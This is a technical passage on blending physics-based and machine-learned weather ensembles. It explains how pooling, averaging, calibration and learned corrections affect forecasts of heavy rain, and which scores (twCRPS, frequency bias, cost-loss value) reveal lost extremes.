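Averaging a sharp map with a blurred one produces a map nearly as blurred as the blurred one. Suppose a physics-based map has the right standard deviation, a learned map trained on squared error has 70% of it, and their correlation is 0.5. Their equal average then has about 74% of the right standard deviation. The average varies too little because the learned map is too smooth and because some of the physics-based map's variability cancels where the two maps disagree.

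This smoothing happens only where the maps disagree. If two models both forecast 80 mm over the same valley, their average is also 80 mm. Models are most likely to agree at short range and on rain from large, well-organised weather systems, such as the one that flooded Dubai. They are least likely to agree on summer thunderstorms, because each model puts the showers in different places.

### Pooling keeps the peaks but can dilute their probability

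For the four-cell storm, pooling the two ensembles gives the true chances of 100 mm, which are 50% in cell 1 and 50% in cell 2. Pooling keeps every member unchanged, so no member loses its peak. The observed rain can therefore exceed every pooled member only if it exceeds every member of both ensembles.

Pooling can make the forecast probability of an extreme less accurate, because the pooled probability is a weighted average of the two ensembles' probabilities and so lies between them. Suppose the true chance of more than 100 mm of rain is 10%. If the physics-based ensemble gives 8% and the learned ensemble gives 2%, an equal pool gives 5%, which is further from the true chance than the physics-based ensemble alone. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true chance and f is the forecast, and only the second term is avoidable. That term is 0.0004 for the physics-based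 ensemble and 0.0025 for the pool, about six times as much. Even with 80% of the weight on the physics-based ensemble, the pool gives 6.8%, which is still less accurate than that ensemble's 8%.

If the two ensembles gave 16% and 4% instead, an equally weighted pool would give exactly 10%. Like an average of two biased forecasts, the pool does well when the truth lies between its members' forecasts.

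NOAA's HGEFS pools 31 physics-based and 31 learned members. If 10 of the physics-based members and none of the learned ones forecast more than 50 mm over a river basin, pooling lowers the forecast chance of that rain from 32% to 16%. A flood service that acts at 20% would act if it used only the physics-based ensemble, but not if it used the pool. Whether not acting is a mistake depends on how reliable the 32% was. If the physics-based ensemble tends to be overconfident about such rain, 16% may be closer to the truth.

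Over many days, the frequency bias of a pool is also easy to predict, because it is the weighted average of the individual ensembles' biases. An ensemble's frequency bias is the number of times its members pass a threshold, divided by the number expected from the observations. The weighted average does not apply to averaged maps, because disagreement between the maps lowers the count further. In the satellite comparison by Schmitt and colleagues, IFS-ENS and the ERA5-trained AIFS both had a frequency bias of about 0.3 for days with more than 50 mm, so a pool of the two would stay at about 0.3.

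Laxmi, the satellite-trained version, comes much closer. The last column of this table is a calculation, not a test.

| Daily rain above | IFS-ENS | Laxmi | Equal pool of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 100 mm | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 300 mm | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Either the physics-based or the learned members can weaken heavy rain in a pooled ensemble, depending on the amount of rain. The physics-based members dilute the learned ones for rainfall up to 100 mm, but above 300 mm the learned members dilute the physics-based ones, and the pool has half as many of these events as IFS-ENS.

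The best mix may therefore change with the amount of rain. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues measured how forecast bias changed with the threshold by comparing the average forecast probability with how often the event happened, but only for temperature. Three days ahead, MOGREPS-UK gave too much probability to both low and high temperatures, while IFS-ENS, AIFS-ENS and the blend of those two mostly had a warm bias. The same measurement for rain would show at which amounts two ensembles err in opposite directions.

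Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also mention weights that vary by threshold, which would let a forecaster trust one ensemble for ordinary rainfall and another for extremes. The weights have to change gradually. Suppose the physics-based ensemble gives an 8% chance of exceeding 50 mm and a 7% chance of exceeding 60 mm, and the learned ensemble gives a 2% chance of exceeding 50 mm. With equal weights at 50 mm and full weight on the physics-based ensemble at 60 mm, the blend would give a 5% chance of exceeding 50 mm and a 7% chance of exceeding 60 mm, which is impossible.

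### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

Calibrating each ensemble first, so that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, removes the bias behind dilution, but pooling the ensembles then creates a different error. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that a weighted average of calibrated event probabilities is not calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to whole distributions and proved that the pooled distribution is too wide.

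An invented example shows why. Suppose heavy rain falls whenever very moist air and strong lifting occur together. Each is present on one day in five, independently of the other, so heavy rain falls on 4% of days. One model uses only the moisture and gives a 20% chance of heavy rain on every moist day. The other uses only the lifting and gives a 20% chance on every day with lifting. Both are perfectly calibrated, because one in five moist days also has lifting, and one in five days with lifting is also moist.

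| Type of day | Share of days | Moisture model | Lifting model | Equal pool | How often heavy rain falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moist air and lifting | 4% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Moist air only | 16% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Lifting only | 16% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the pool gives 20%, heavy rain always follows, and when it gives 10%, it never does. The pool's average probability over all days is 4%, which matches how often heavy rain occurs, so its frequency bias is 1. But it spreads that probability over too many days and gives only 20% on days when heavy rain is certain. When two forecasts based on different evidence agree, they should together give more confidence than either one alone, but an average can't exceed the higher of the two.

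IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS start from the same analysis, so they use much of the same information and the effect should be weaker than in this example. The effect is stronger for ensembles from different centres, which also gain more from pooling.

Gneiting and Ranjan's general proof uses the position of the observation within the forecast distribution. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of less rain than actually fell, the position is 0.7. Over many days, a calibrated forecast's positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's position is the weighted average of its members' positions, so, as with averaged maps, it varies less than they do unless they are perfectly correlated. If two calibrated members' positions have a correlation of 0.6, an equal pool's positions have a variance of 1/15. The observation then falls near the middle of the pool's range too often, so the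 range is too wide. The proof also covers rain, which has a nonzero probability of being exactly zero.

Gneiting and Ranjan think linear pools have done so well in practice partly because pooling adds width to forecasts that are often too narrow. Most of the British temperature ensembles were too narrow, and of the two-model blends, MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-ENS had the best match between spread and error at every range except day five. Rain ensembles may also be too narrow. In tests by Schmitt and colleagues, the ERA5-trained AIFS had only half as much spread as error for rain, so a wider pool would probably help there.

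If the members are already calibrated, the beta-transformed linear pool is an alternative to the second round of EMOS in the British blends. It passes the pooled probability that rainfall will be at or below each amount through a curve with two parameters, α and β, which leaves the probability unchanged if both are 1. Gneiting and Ranjan show that this can correct a pool that is too wide or too narrow, which changing the weights of an ordinary pool can't always do. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) explains how to fit α, β and the weight together by minimising the CRPS over recent forecasts, for variables including rain.

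This kind of correction can harm forecasts of heavy rain if its shape is fitted mainly to ordinary days. With α and β both equal to 2, the curve narrows the distribution evenly on both sides. A 30% chance of exceeding some amount becomes about 22%, but a 5% chance becomes only 0.7%. This helps if the pool is too wide everywhere, but if it is too wide for everyday rain and already gives too little probability to extremes, the curve lowers that probability much further. A curve with α at 1 and β at 0.77 would instead raise a 5% chance to about 10%, the true figure in the earlier example of 8% and 2%. Choosing between such curves requires a record with enough heavy rain, because the CRPS of a short record depends mostly on light and moderate rain.

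### Averaging amounts instead of probabilities

Quantile averaging, another way to combine two ensembles, averages the rainfall amounts at each probability level, instead of averaging the probabilities at each amount as a pool does. With two ensembles of equal size, a forecaster sorts the members of each from driest to wettest at every place, then averages the driest member of one with the driest of the other, and so on up to the wettest.

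If two forecasts are bell curves with means 6 °C apart and standard deviations of 2 °C, averaging their quantiles gives a bell curve that also has a standard deviation of 2 °C, while pooling them gives a standard deviation of 3.6 °C. Quantile averaging therefore suits ensembles that already have the right spread, because it avoids the width that pooling adds when the means differ.

Quantile averaging also preserves peaks better than averaging the maps, because it averages the wettest members of one ensemble with the wettest members of the other. Suppose 60% of one ensemble and 40% of the other have 100 mm in a cell and the rest are dry. After quantile averaging, the wettest 40% of members still have 100 mm, the next 20% have 50 mm, and the others are dry. Averaging the two ensemble means gives 50 mm.

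But quantile averaging reduces the amount when one ensemble is much drier. Take ten members from each of two ensembles:

| | Seven driest members | Eighth | Ninth | Wettest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble 1 (mm) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Ensemble 2 (mm) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Quantile average (mm) | 0 | 10 | 25 | 70 |

Whether the pool or the quantile average gives a higher chance of heavy rain depends on the threshold. One of the pool's 20 members has 100 mm, so the pool gives a 5% chance of more than 80 mm. The quantile average gives no chance of more than 80 mm because none of its members exceeds 70 mm. For more than 50 mm, however, the quantile average gives a 10% chance and the pool gives 5%.

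Far out in the tail, pooling two ensembles usually gives a higher probability of heavy rain than averaging their quantiles. Suppose rain in both ensembles has an exponential distribution, with an 8% chance of more than 50 mm in one and 2% in the other. The chances of more than 100 mm are then 0.64% and 0.04%. The pool gives 5% for 50 mm and 0.34% for 100 mm, while the quantile average gives 4.6% and 0.22%. At 100 mm, the pool therefore has about half the wetter ensemble's probability, and the quantile average has about a third. This makes quantile averaging a poor choice if the wetter ensemble is more reliable.

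### What tests on heavy rain there are

Studies that pool physics-based and learned ensembles have mostly left out heavy rain. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, who knew of no earlier analysis of adding a learned ensemble to a blend like theirs, tested temperature and wind. Much the same team presented a poster, *Value of including AI weather models within a multi-model probabilistic blend* (Sop, Evans and colleagues, 2026), at the European Meteorological Society's annual meeting in September. Its abstract describes a plan to measure how AIFS-ENS affects forecasts across a range of thresholds, but it gives no results and does not mention rain. NOAA's hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, forecasts precipitation, but NOAA's summary of its performance gives no scores for rain above particular amounts.

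The closest evidence comes from China, where Wang, Cao and colleagues compared six physics-based models with MAIT, the national weather service's operational blend of several models. They checked 24-hour rainfall forecasts for April to September 2025 against observations from 2,411 stations. The comparison included no learned weather model, but the six models disagree about heavy rain in a relevant way. The table shows the frequency bias at four rainfall amounts and the CSI at two. The row for the mean of the six averages their frequency biases, which gives the bias that an equal pool would have.

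| Forecast | Bias, 0.1 mm | Bias, 25 mm | Bias, 50 mm | Bias, 100 mm | CSI, 50 mm | CSI, 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 1.71 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.152 | 0.042 |
| GFS (United States) | 1.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.170 | 0.057 |
| ICON (Germany) | 1.60 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.169 | 0.054 |
| CMA-Meso (China) | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.162 | 0.049 |
| CMA-GD (China) | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.16 | 0.177 | 0.059 |
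| CMA-SH9 (China) | 1.47 | 1.65 | 2.10 | 2.16 | 0.148 | 0.049 |
| Mean of the six | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.82 | | |
| MAIT blend | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.223 | 0.107 |

The three models from outside China forecast 50 mm at most about half as often as it fell, while the three Chinese models forecast it too often. An equal pool of all six would forecast 50 mm almost exactly as often as it fell, but a pool of only the three models from outside China would forecast it less than half as often. All six models forecast light rain (0.1 mm) too often, and no pool with positive weights could remove that excess.

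A pool of the two models would have a better frequency bias than either because their biases cancel, but it wouldn't necessarily be much better at forecasting heavy rain on the right days and in the right places. The table's figures imply that CMA-SH9 caught about 40% of the events above 50 mm and ECMWF about 19%, but around four out of five of CMA-SH9's forecast events were false alarms, compared with just over half of ECMWF's, so the two models have almost the same CSI.

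MAIT predicted heavy rain better than the best single model. Its CSI was 26% higher at 50 mm and 81% higher at 100 mm, and it didn't forecast too little heavy rain. A plain average, which flattens peaks, could not have produced this result. If one of six models forecasts 0.6 mm and the others forecast none, the average is 0.1 mm, so a plain average would have forecast light rain even more often than most of its members. MAIT forecast light rain about as often as it fell, so it must also select among the forecasts or adjust their amounts. Its score for heavy rain therefore doesn't show that averaging alone is safe.

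In a hybrid ensemble, the choice of physics-based model may matter as much as the method of combining. Like most learned models, ECMWF's ensemble has a dry bias at high rainfall amounts. A regional model that forecasts heavy rain too often, like the Chinese ones, could offset that bias, but with more false alarms. NOAA could test the effect of pooling with forecasts it already makes, by counting how many members of HGEFS, and of each of its halves, forecast more than 50 mm and comparing the counts with rain gauges.

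## Which scores reveal a loss of extremes?

A pooled ensemble can have a better CRPS and RMSE than every ensemble in it while its heavy-rain forecasts get worse. Both scores are averages over all days, and most days have no heavy rain, so a modest improvement on those days can outweigh a loss on the few days that do.

### How ordinary days hide the loss

In an invented 100-day record, a physics-based ensemble and a learned ensemble each have ten members. On 90 ordinary days, 5 mm of rain falls, every physics-based member forecasts 9 mm, and every learned member forecasts 1 mm. The other ten days carry a risk of a severe storm. The storm brings 80 mm on three of them, and 20 mm falls on the other seven. On each of the ten days, three physics-based members forecast 80 mm and seven forecast 20 mm, matching the storm's frequency, while all the learned members forecast 20 mm.

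| Ensemble | CRPS (mm) | RMSE of the ensemble mean (mm) | CRPS counting only amounts above 50 mm (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 4.86 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| Learned | 5.40 | 11.1 | 0.90 |
| Equal pool | 3.20 | 9.1 | 0.70 |

The pool has the best CRPS by a wide margin and the best RMSE, because the two ensembles err in opposite directions on ordinary days. But on days with a storm risk, it gives a 15% chance of 80 mm, while the physics-based ensemble correctly gives 30%. Only the last column shows this underestimate.

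Ordinary days contribute 3.6 mm of the physics-based ensemble's CRPS of 4.86 mm, and amounts above 50 mm contribute only 13%. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, by Loveday and Hertneky, splits the CRPS of two models by rainfall amount and finds a similar pattern in real rain, where the lower, more common amounts dominate the score. The RMSE depends more on heavy rain because it squares the errors, but the pool still has the lower RMSE in this example because it forecasts ordinary days better.

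### Giving weight to heavy amounts

The last column of the table is the threshold-weighted CRPS, or twCRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan set out in 2011:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of z mm or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is one if the observed rain y was z mm or less and zero otherwise. The evaluator chooses the weight w(z). A weight of one everywhere gives the plain CRPS. A weight of one above 50 mm and zero below it counts only errors in the probabilities of amounts above 50 mm.

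For an ensemble, the evaluator can get the same result by raising every value below 50 mm to 50 mm, in both the forecast and the observation, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. On a day when 80 mm falls, the physics-based ensemble then has seven members at 50 mm and three at 80 mm. The members' average distance from the observation is 21 mm, and half the average distance between members is 6.3 mm, so the score is 21 − 6.3 = 14.7 mm. The score is 2.7 mm on a stormy day with only 20 mm and zero on an ordinary day. Over the 100 days the scores total 63 mm, or 0.63 mm a day.

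The twCRPS ignores all errors below the threshold, so it is best used alongside the plain CRPS. It also depends on few cases, only ten of the 100 days here, and a real test needs a long record to distinguish two good ensembles.

Some other scores for extremes would not reveal the loss at all. Almeida and colleagues used one based on the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as a user lowers the probability needed for action. This score depends only on the order of the forecast probabilities. If no learned member forecasts more than 50 mm, an equal pool halves every probability the physics-based ensemble gave for exceeding that amount, so the order and the score stay the same.

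### Why it is wrong to score only the extreme days

Scoring only the days when an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who always predict one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated cases. The observations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A skilled forecaster can know in advance the part of each observation that accounts for a third of the variance, and the rest is random.

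The "perfect" forecast uses everything that can be known, the "unconditional" forecast is always 0, and the "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to the perfect one.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst over all cases and the best on the largest 5%. As with record temperatures, even the perfect forecast underestimates cases chosen for being extreme. The largest 5% of observations average about 2.1, while the perfect forecast for them averages about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist forecast is about 1.1 too high. A forecaster whom the public judges only after disasters must therefore choose between forecasting honestly and looking good, which is the dilemma of the title.

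In the rain example, an ensemble in which every member forecasts 80 mm every day would be perfect on the three days when 80 mm fell. Over all 100 days, its twCRPS above 50 mm is 29.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for the physics-based ensemble. Threshold weighting avoids the dilemma because it weights amounts of rain and scores every day, so false alarms count too.

Reporting separate results for extreme and ordinary days biases the evaluation because it sorts cases by outcome, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains. Sorting by the forecast avoids this bias, according to Lerch and colleagues. For example, an evaluator can take all the days with a forecast of more than 50 mm and check how much rain fell.

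### Counting events and comparing quantiles

The twCRPS shows which ensemble forecasts heavy amounts worse, but not whether it forecasts them too rarely, too often or on the wrong days. Frequency bias shows whether it forecasts them too rarely or too often. In the example, the frequency bias at 50 mm is 1 for the physics-based ensemble, 0 for the learned one and 0.5 for the pool.

A quantile plot compares forecasts with observations across all amounts. The evaluator sorts the forecasts and the observations separately by size, then plots each forecast value against the observed value of the same rank. Points below the diagonal mean the forecasts are too low at that level of rarity. GraphCast's 95th percentile of 20 mm a day over the Indian monsoon region, against 29 mm in the satellite data, would be one such point. Unlike a frequency bias at a single threshold, the plot shows the amount at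 which the shortage begins. Neither check detects a model that forecasts the right amounts on the wrong days, like Model C in the earlier table.

ECMWF's evaluators use quantile plots that highlight values above the 99th percentile, threshold-weighted errors, and counts of hits, misses and false alarms at weather stations. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026) shows why the counts matter. In forecasts of extreme summer heat in European mountains made three days ahead, AIFS had slightly more hits than the IFS, but it ran too warm and had many more false alarms.

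The same comparison shows how an average over stations can hide large errors. In winter forecasts three days ahead, AIFS was almost 5 °C too warm at one valley station, mainly because it missed the pool of cold air that collects there at night. At a mountain-top station it was 1.4 °C too cold, while the IFS was 4.6 °C too cold. ECMWF now has a standard set of scores for extremes of rain, wind and temperature. *Forecasting extremes* (Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, 2026) uses it to compare AIFS-ENS with IFS-ENS, with separate results for flat and mountainous terrain.

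### What counts as the truth

The choice of reference data can reverse a ranking of models. Loveday and Hertneky note that ERA5 has too little rain over the United States. A test against ERA5 would not detect the same bias in a model trained on it. Messori and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dahl and others as evidence that learned models that do well against ERA5 may have no advantage over physics-based models when both are tested against weather station observations.

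Tropical cyclone forecasts can be scored against best-track data instead of ERA5. Warning centres compile these estimates of each storm's position and strength after the event. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the inner core of a strong cyclone, so its cyclones tend to be too weak. A model that reproduces this bias scores well against ERA5 but poorly against best-track data. Messori and colleagues report that conclusions about cyclone intensity can reverse depending on which reference is used.

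Almeida and colleagues scored their forecasts of the 2022 Pakistan floods against ERA5, although its rainfall data are less reliable in the tropics and where observations are sparse. They expect the ranking of the models to be more robust than the scores, since every model was scored against the same reference. That expectation is reasonable for comparisons among models trained on ERA5, but less so for those with IFS-ENS, which was not trained on it.

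Rain gauges are independent of the models, but they measure rain at a point, not over a grid box. In the earlier example of a thunderstorm that drops 100 mm on part of a 28 km box, for an average of 13 mm, a gauge somewhere in the box has a 13% chance of recording 100 mm and otherwise records nothing. Over many such storms, a perfect forecast of the box average would never reach 50 mm, so its frequency bias at that threshold would be zero when scored against gauges. Evaluators can avoid this mismatch by averaging the observations over the same boxes, as Schmitt and colleagues did with satellite data, or by converting the box forecast into a range of possible values at a point.

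### A test against American rain gauges

Loveday and Hertneky combined threshold weighting with a method for comparing models on different grids. They tested GraphCast, started from NOAA's analysis, against HRRR, the American physics-based model with 3 km grid boxes. They scored 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024, each up to 48 hours ahead, against six-hour rainfall at automated gauges across the contiguous United States. The twCRPS counted amounts above the local 99th percentile in ERA5 for 1990 to 2020.

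Loveday and Hertneky also treated all the grid boxes around a gauge as members of an ensemble, to reduce the double penalty for slightly misplaced storms. An area of about 21 by 27 km contains 63 HRRR boxes and one GraphCast box, and an area of about 63 by 81 km contains 567 HRRR boxes and nine GraphCast boxes.

| Comparison | Plain CRPS | twCRPS above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Single box at the gauge | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all ranges |
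| Similar areas around the gauge | HRRR better at all ranges | HRRR better at shorter ranges only |

For single boxes, GraphCast had a better twCRPS for heavy rain than HRRR, although the quantile plots show that GraphCast forecast heavy rain far too rarely and that HRRR's distribution closely matched the gauges. The twCRPS did not reveal the shortage because, for a single-valued forecast, it is just the absolute error above the threshold, which favours the median. If there is a 30% chance of 80 mm and a 70% chance of 20 mm, and the threshold is 50 mm, a forecast of 20 mm has an expected twCRPS of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for a forecast of 80 mm. The twCRPS is a good test of lost extremes only for probabilistic forecasts.

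Grid size explains only part of GraphCast's shortage of heavy amounts. When Loveday and Hertneky averaged HRRR over 63 boxes, HRRR's heavy amounts fell, but not nearly as low as GraphCast's. The comparison over the smaller area is also weaker because it sets 63 values against a single GraphCast value. The larger area is fairer, with 567 values against nine.

For rain above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was statistically significantly better than GraphCast only at six hours and only over the larger area. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that the radar data in HRRR's starting conditions may explain its short-range lead, but they did not test this. They also rescored the models after adjusting each one's rain amounts to fit the gauges, to see how well each separates days of heavy rain from other days. HRRR was still better at six hours, but from 24 hours onward GraphCast was slightly, though not significantly,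 better over the larger area. A blend of the two would probably need to give HRRR most of the weight for the first few hours and much less a day ahead.

### What a miss costs

The harm from underestimating extremes depends on who uses the forecast. In the standard cost-loss model, a user can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L if the event happens. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so the user should protect when p is above C/L.

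In the 100-day example, a user who loses €10,000 on each unprotected day of heavy rain and can protect for €2,000 a day has a cost-loss ratio of 0.2. The physics-based ensemble gives a 30% chance of heavy rain on the ten risky days, so the user protects on all ten and pays €20,000. The pool gives 15%, so the user never protects and loses €30,000 on the three days of heavy rain. The pool has the best CRPS but costs this user €10,000 more. Users with ratios below 0.15 or above 0.30 would make the same choice with either ensemble, so they would lose nothing from pooling.

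With a single forecast, users cannot choose the probability at which to act. For ten days of heavy rain, using Model A from the earlier table of hits and false alarms leads to eight days of protection and four losses, while using Model B leads to 18 days of protection and two losses. Model B is cheaper whenever C/L is below 0.2. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in ECMWF's single forecasts for some cities in southern Europe. The physics-based HRES caught more of the extremes and was more valuable where protection is cheap, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection is expensive.

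According to the World Bank's *README* (2026) for the study's code, the test used one year of five-day forecasts of temperature and wind, but not rain, in southern Europe and South Asia. It used ERA5 as the truth and the local 90th percentile as the main threshold. Olivetti and colleagues also added penalties for consecutive misses, because losses can compound, and for consecutive false alarms, because users stop trusting the forecast. The choice of penalty often changed which model was more valuable. A user with both forecasts could take protective action when either one predicts an extreme if protection is cheap, and only when both do if it is expensive.

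An ensemble suits more users than a single forecast because each user can act at a different probability. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a learned ensemble's one-day forecasts of unusual warmth had value for users with cost-loss ratios (C/L) from 0.01 to 0.71, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for a single forecast. Users with low ratios matter most for rare events because a forecast's value peaks where C/L equals the event's frequency, as *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes. For a one-in-100 rainfall, that ratio is 0.01. Without a forecast, always protecting and never protecting cost a user with that ratio the same, so a good forecast helps the most. A miss costs that user 100 times as much as a day of protection, so a dry bias, which causes more misses, is especially expensive.

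### What a test of a hybrid ensemble should report

- The plain CRPS and the twCRPS over all days, for the hybrid and for each ensemble in it, with a correction for the number of members.
- The twCRPS at several thresholds, including one above the highest value in the training data. This gives the separate results for record events that Messori and colleagues recommend without choosing days by their outcome.
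- Frequency bias at the same thresholds, and a quantile plot that extends beyond the 99th percentile.
- Scores against rain gauges or another reference independent of all the models, with an account of how the test compares boxes with points.
- Separate results by region, terrain and forecast range, with the number of heavy-rain events and a confidence interval for each.
- Economic value for users with cheap and with expensive protection.

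## Can learned corrections restore heavy rain?

Averaging or pooling forecasts does not remove a dry bias that the models share, so a hybrid ensemble that forecasts too little heavy rain needs a correction. Learned corrections can make heavy rain about as frequent in the forecasts as in observations, but only if the training rewards matching that frequency. A correction trained to minimize average error usually reduces heavy rain further.

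### Learning only the error

A network that corrects a physics-based forecast has to learn only the remaining error, whereas one that forecasts the weather by itself has to learn how the atmosphere moves. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a network that corrects wind forecasts at Dutch weather stations. The raw wind forecast goes directly into the last layer, so the other layers mainly have to learn how the observations deviate from it.

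Learning to correct a forecast takes less data and computing than learning to produce one. In *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct IFS-ENS rain using four years of forecasts. Training took one to three days per model on a single graphics chip. A standard desktop computer can produce 1,000 corrected ensemble members for seven forecast ranges in under half an hour, and forecasters in Kenya and Ethiopia use the system every day.

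Messori and colleagues reviewed such corrections and found that they improve forecasts of extremes fairly consistently. One network cut the RMSE of a fine-grid regional model's rain forecasts by 13–16% and did best on extreme events. Another improved ECMWF's rain forecasts over East China at all intensities. Most of these studies compare the corrected forecast with the raw one, which is easy to beat, and Messori and colleagues call for independent evaluations in addition to the developers' own.

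### How a better score can mean less heavy rain

Suppose that rain forecasts for a town have a standard deviation of 10 mm and the observations have one of 12 mm. Both have a mean of 10 mm, and their correlation is 0.6. The forecasts vary too little, so a correction should presumably increase the heavy amounts.

The least-squares correction, the straight line with the smallest squared error, pulls forecasts toward the mean. Its slope is the correlation times the ratio of the observed to the forecast standard deviation, 0.6 × 12/10 = 0.72. With a mean of 10 mm, a forecast of 60 mm becomes 10 + 0.72 × 50 = 46 mm. Quantile matching does not use the correlation and stretches the forecasts until they vary as much as the observations. Its slope is 12/10 = 1.2, so 60 mm becomes 70 mm.

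| Correction | A 60 mm forecast becomes | Standard deviation of the forecasts (mm) | Mean squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 mm | 10.0 | 100 |
| Least squares | 46 mm | 7.2 | 92 |
| Quantile matching | 70 mm | 12.0 | 115 |
| Always forecast the mean | 10 mm | 0 | 144 |

Least squares gives the lowest error but the weakest extremes. The corrected forecast reaches 60 mm only if the raw model forecasts 79 mm. Quantile matching gives realistic extremes but a larger error than the raw forecast.

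Both results are valid. When the raw forecast is 60 mm, the observed rain averages about 46 mm because some of those forecasts put the storm in the wrong place, so 46 mm is the best single guess. Quantile matching is the better choice for a forecaster who wants 70 mm to appear on the map as often as it falls, although it will often appear on the wrong day.

A least-squares correction increases heavy rain forecasts only if the correlation between forecast and observed rain exceeds the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to the observed one, here 0.83. Correlations fall as the forecast range grows, so the correction pulls forecasts closer to the average. At a correlation of 0.3, it would reduce a 60 mm forecast to 28 mm.

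### Forecasting a distribution

The conflict is much milder if the correction produces a probability distribution instead of one number. In the example, the errors left after least squares have a standard deviation of 9.6 mm. If those errors follow a bell curve, a raw forecast of 60 mm becomes a distribution centred on 46 mm with a 7% chance of more than 60 mm. A user who would suffer badly from flooding can act on that 7% chance, which a single forecast of 46 mm would not show.

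EMOS, the bell-curve correction from the British temperature blends, works this way. Wind speed can't be negative, so Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, cut the bell curve off at zero and set its two parameters as

μ = a + b²m and σ² = c² + d²S²

where m is the mean of the 50 members and S² their variance. Squaring b, c and d keeps the variance from going negative and ensures that a windier ensemble gives a windier forecast. For each station and forecast range, they chose the four coefficients that gave the lowest CRPS over the previous 60 days, then moved the window forward a day and fitted them again.

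Kocsis and Baran used EMOS to correct forecasts from the physics-based IFS-ENS and the learned AIFS-ENS, and compared them at 9,246 weather stations from September to November 2025. Before correction, the CRPS of AIFS-ENS was about 4% worse than that of IFS-ENS at every lead time, and both ensembles were worse than a baseline made from each station's last 50 observations. After correction, both were better than this baseline up to day 11, and most of the gap between them was gone. IFS-ENS was significantly better only in the first four days and on day 15, while AIFS-ENS was very slightly better from day 5 to day 12. Much of the apparent advantage of IFS-ENS therefore came from errors that EMOS can remove with four coefficients. Part of it may also come from the finer grid of IFS-ENS.

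Correction also worked for strong winds. Kocsis and Baran scored forecasts of each station's 95th percentile, the speed the wind should exceed one time in twenty. One day ahead, the corrected forecasts beat the baseline by more than 30%, and their lead remained significant for eight days. After day 7, EMOS fell behind at this percentile, and quantile regression, which fits each percentile separately without assuming a particular distribution shape, did better.

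Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested whether to correct temperature forecasts before or after blending them. They fitted EMOS at each British site on forecasts from October 2024 and blended AIFS-ENS with the Met Office's global ensemble, MOGREPS-G, in equal parts. Correcting each ensemble first improved the blend at every range. They then corrected the blend itself by reading percentiles off its probabilities, treating these as the members of a new ensemble and fitting EMOS to it. This improved the forecasts further, as expected for a pool of calibrated forecasts. The test used one month of training data and did not include rain, so it doesn't show whether a second EMOS would preserve the upper tail of a rain forecast.

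Isotonic distributional regression (IDR) assumes no particular curve, only that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of exceeding any given amount. Under that constraint, it finds the distributions with the lowest CRPS on past cases. Cooper and colleagues found that IDR and their neural network improved IFS-ENS about equally, and that IDR improved the learned models FuXi and GraphCast nearly as much. Uncorrected IFS-ENS forecasts of daily rain were worse than the climatological record after two to three days, while all the corrected forecasts were still better than it after a week.

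EMOS and IDR correct each place separately, which is a drawback for flood forecasting. Suppose two valleys feed the same river, and each has a 10% chance of 50 mm. If the same storm would hit both, there is a 10% chance of 100 mm in total. If a storm can hit only one of them, there is no chance of 100 mm, but each valley's forecast is the same in both cases. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), which applied IDR to physics-based and learned forecasts over Africa, also distinguishes skill at each point from information that a user can act on.

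### Matching the observed amounts

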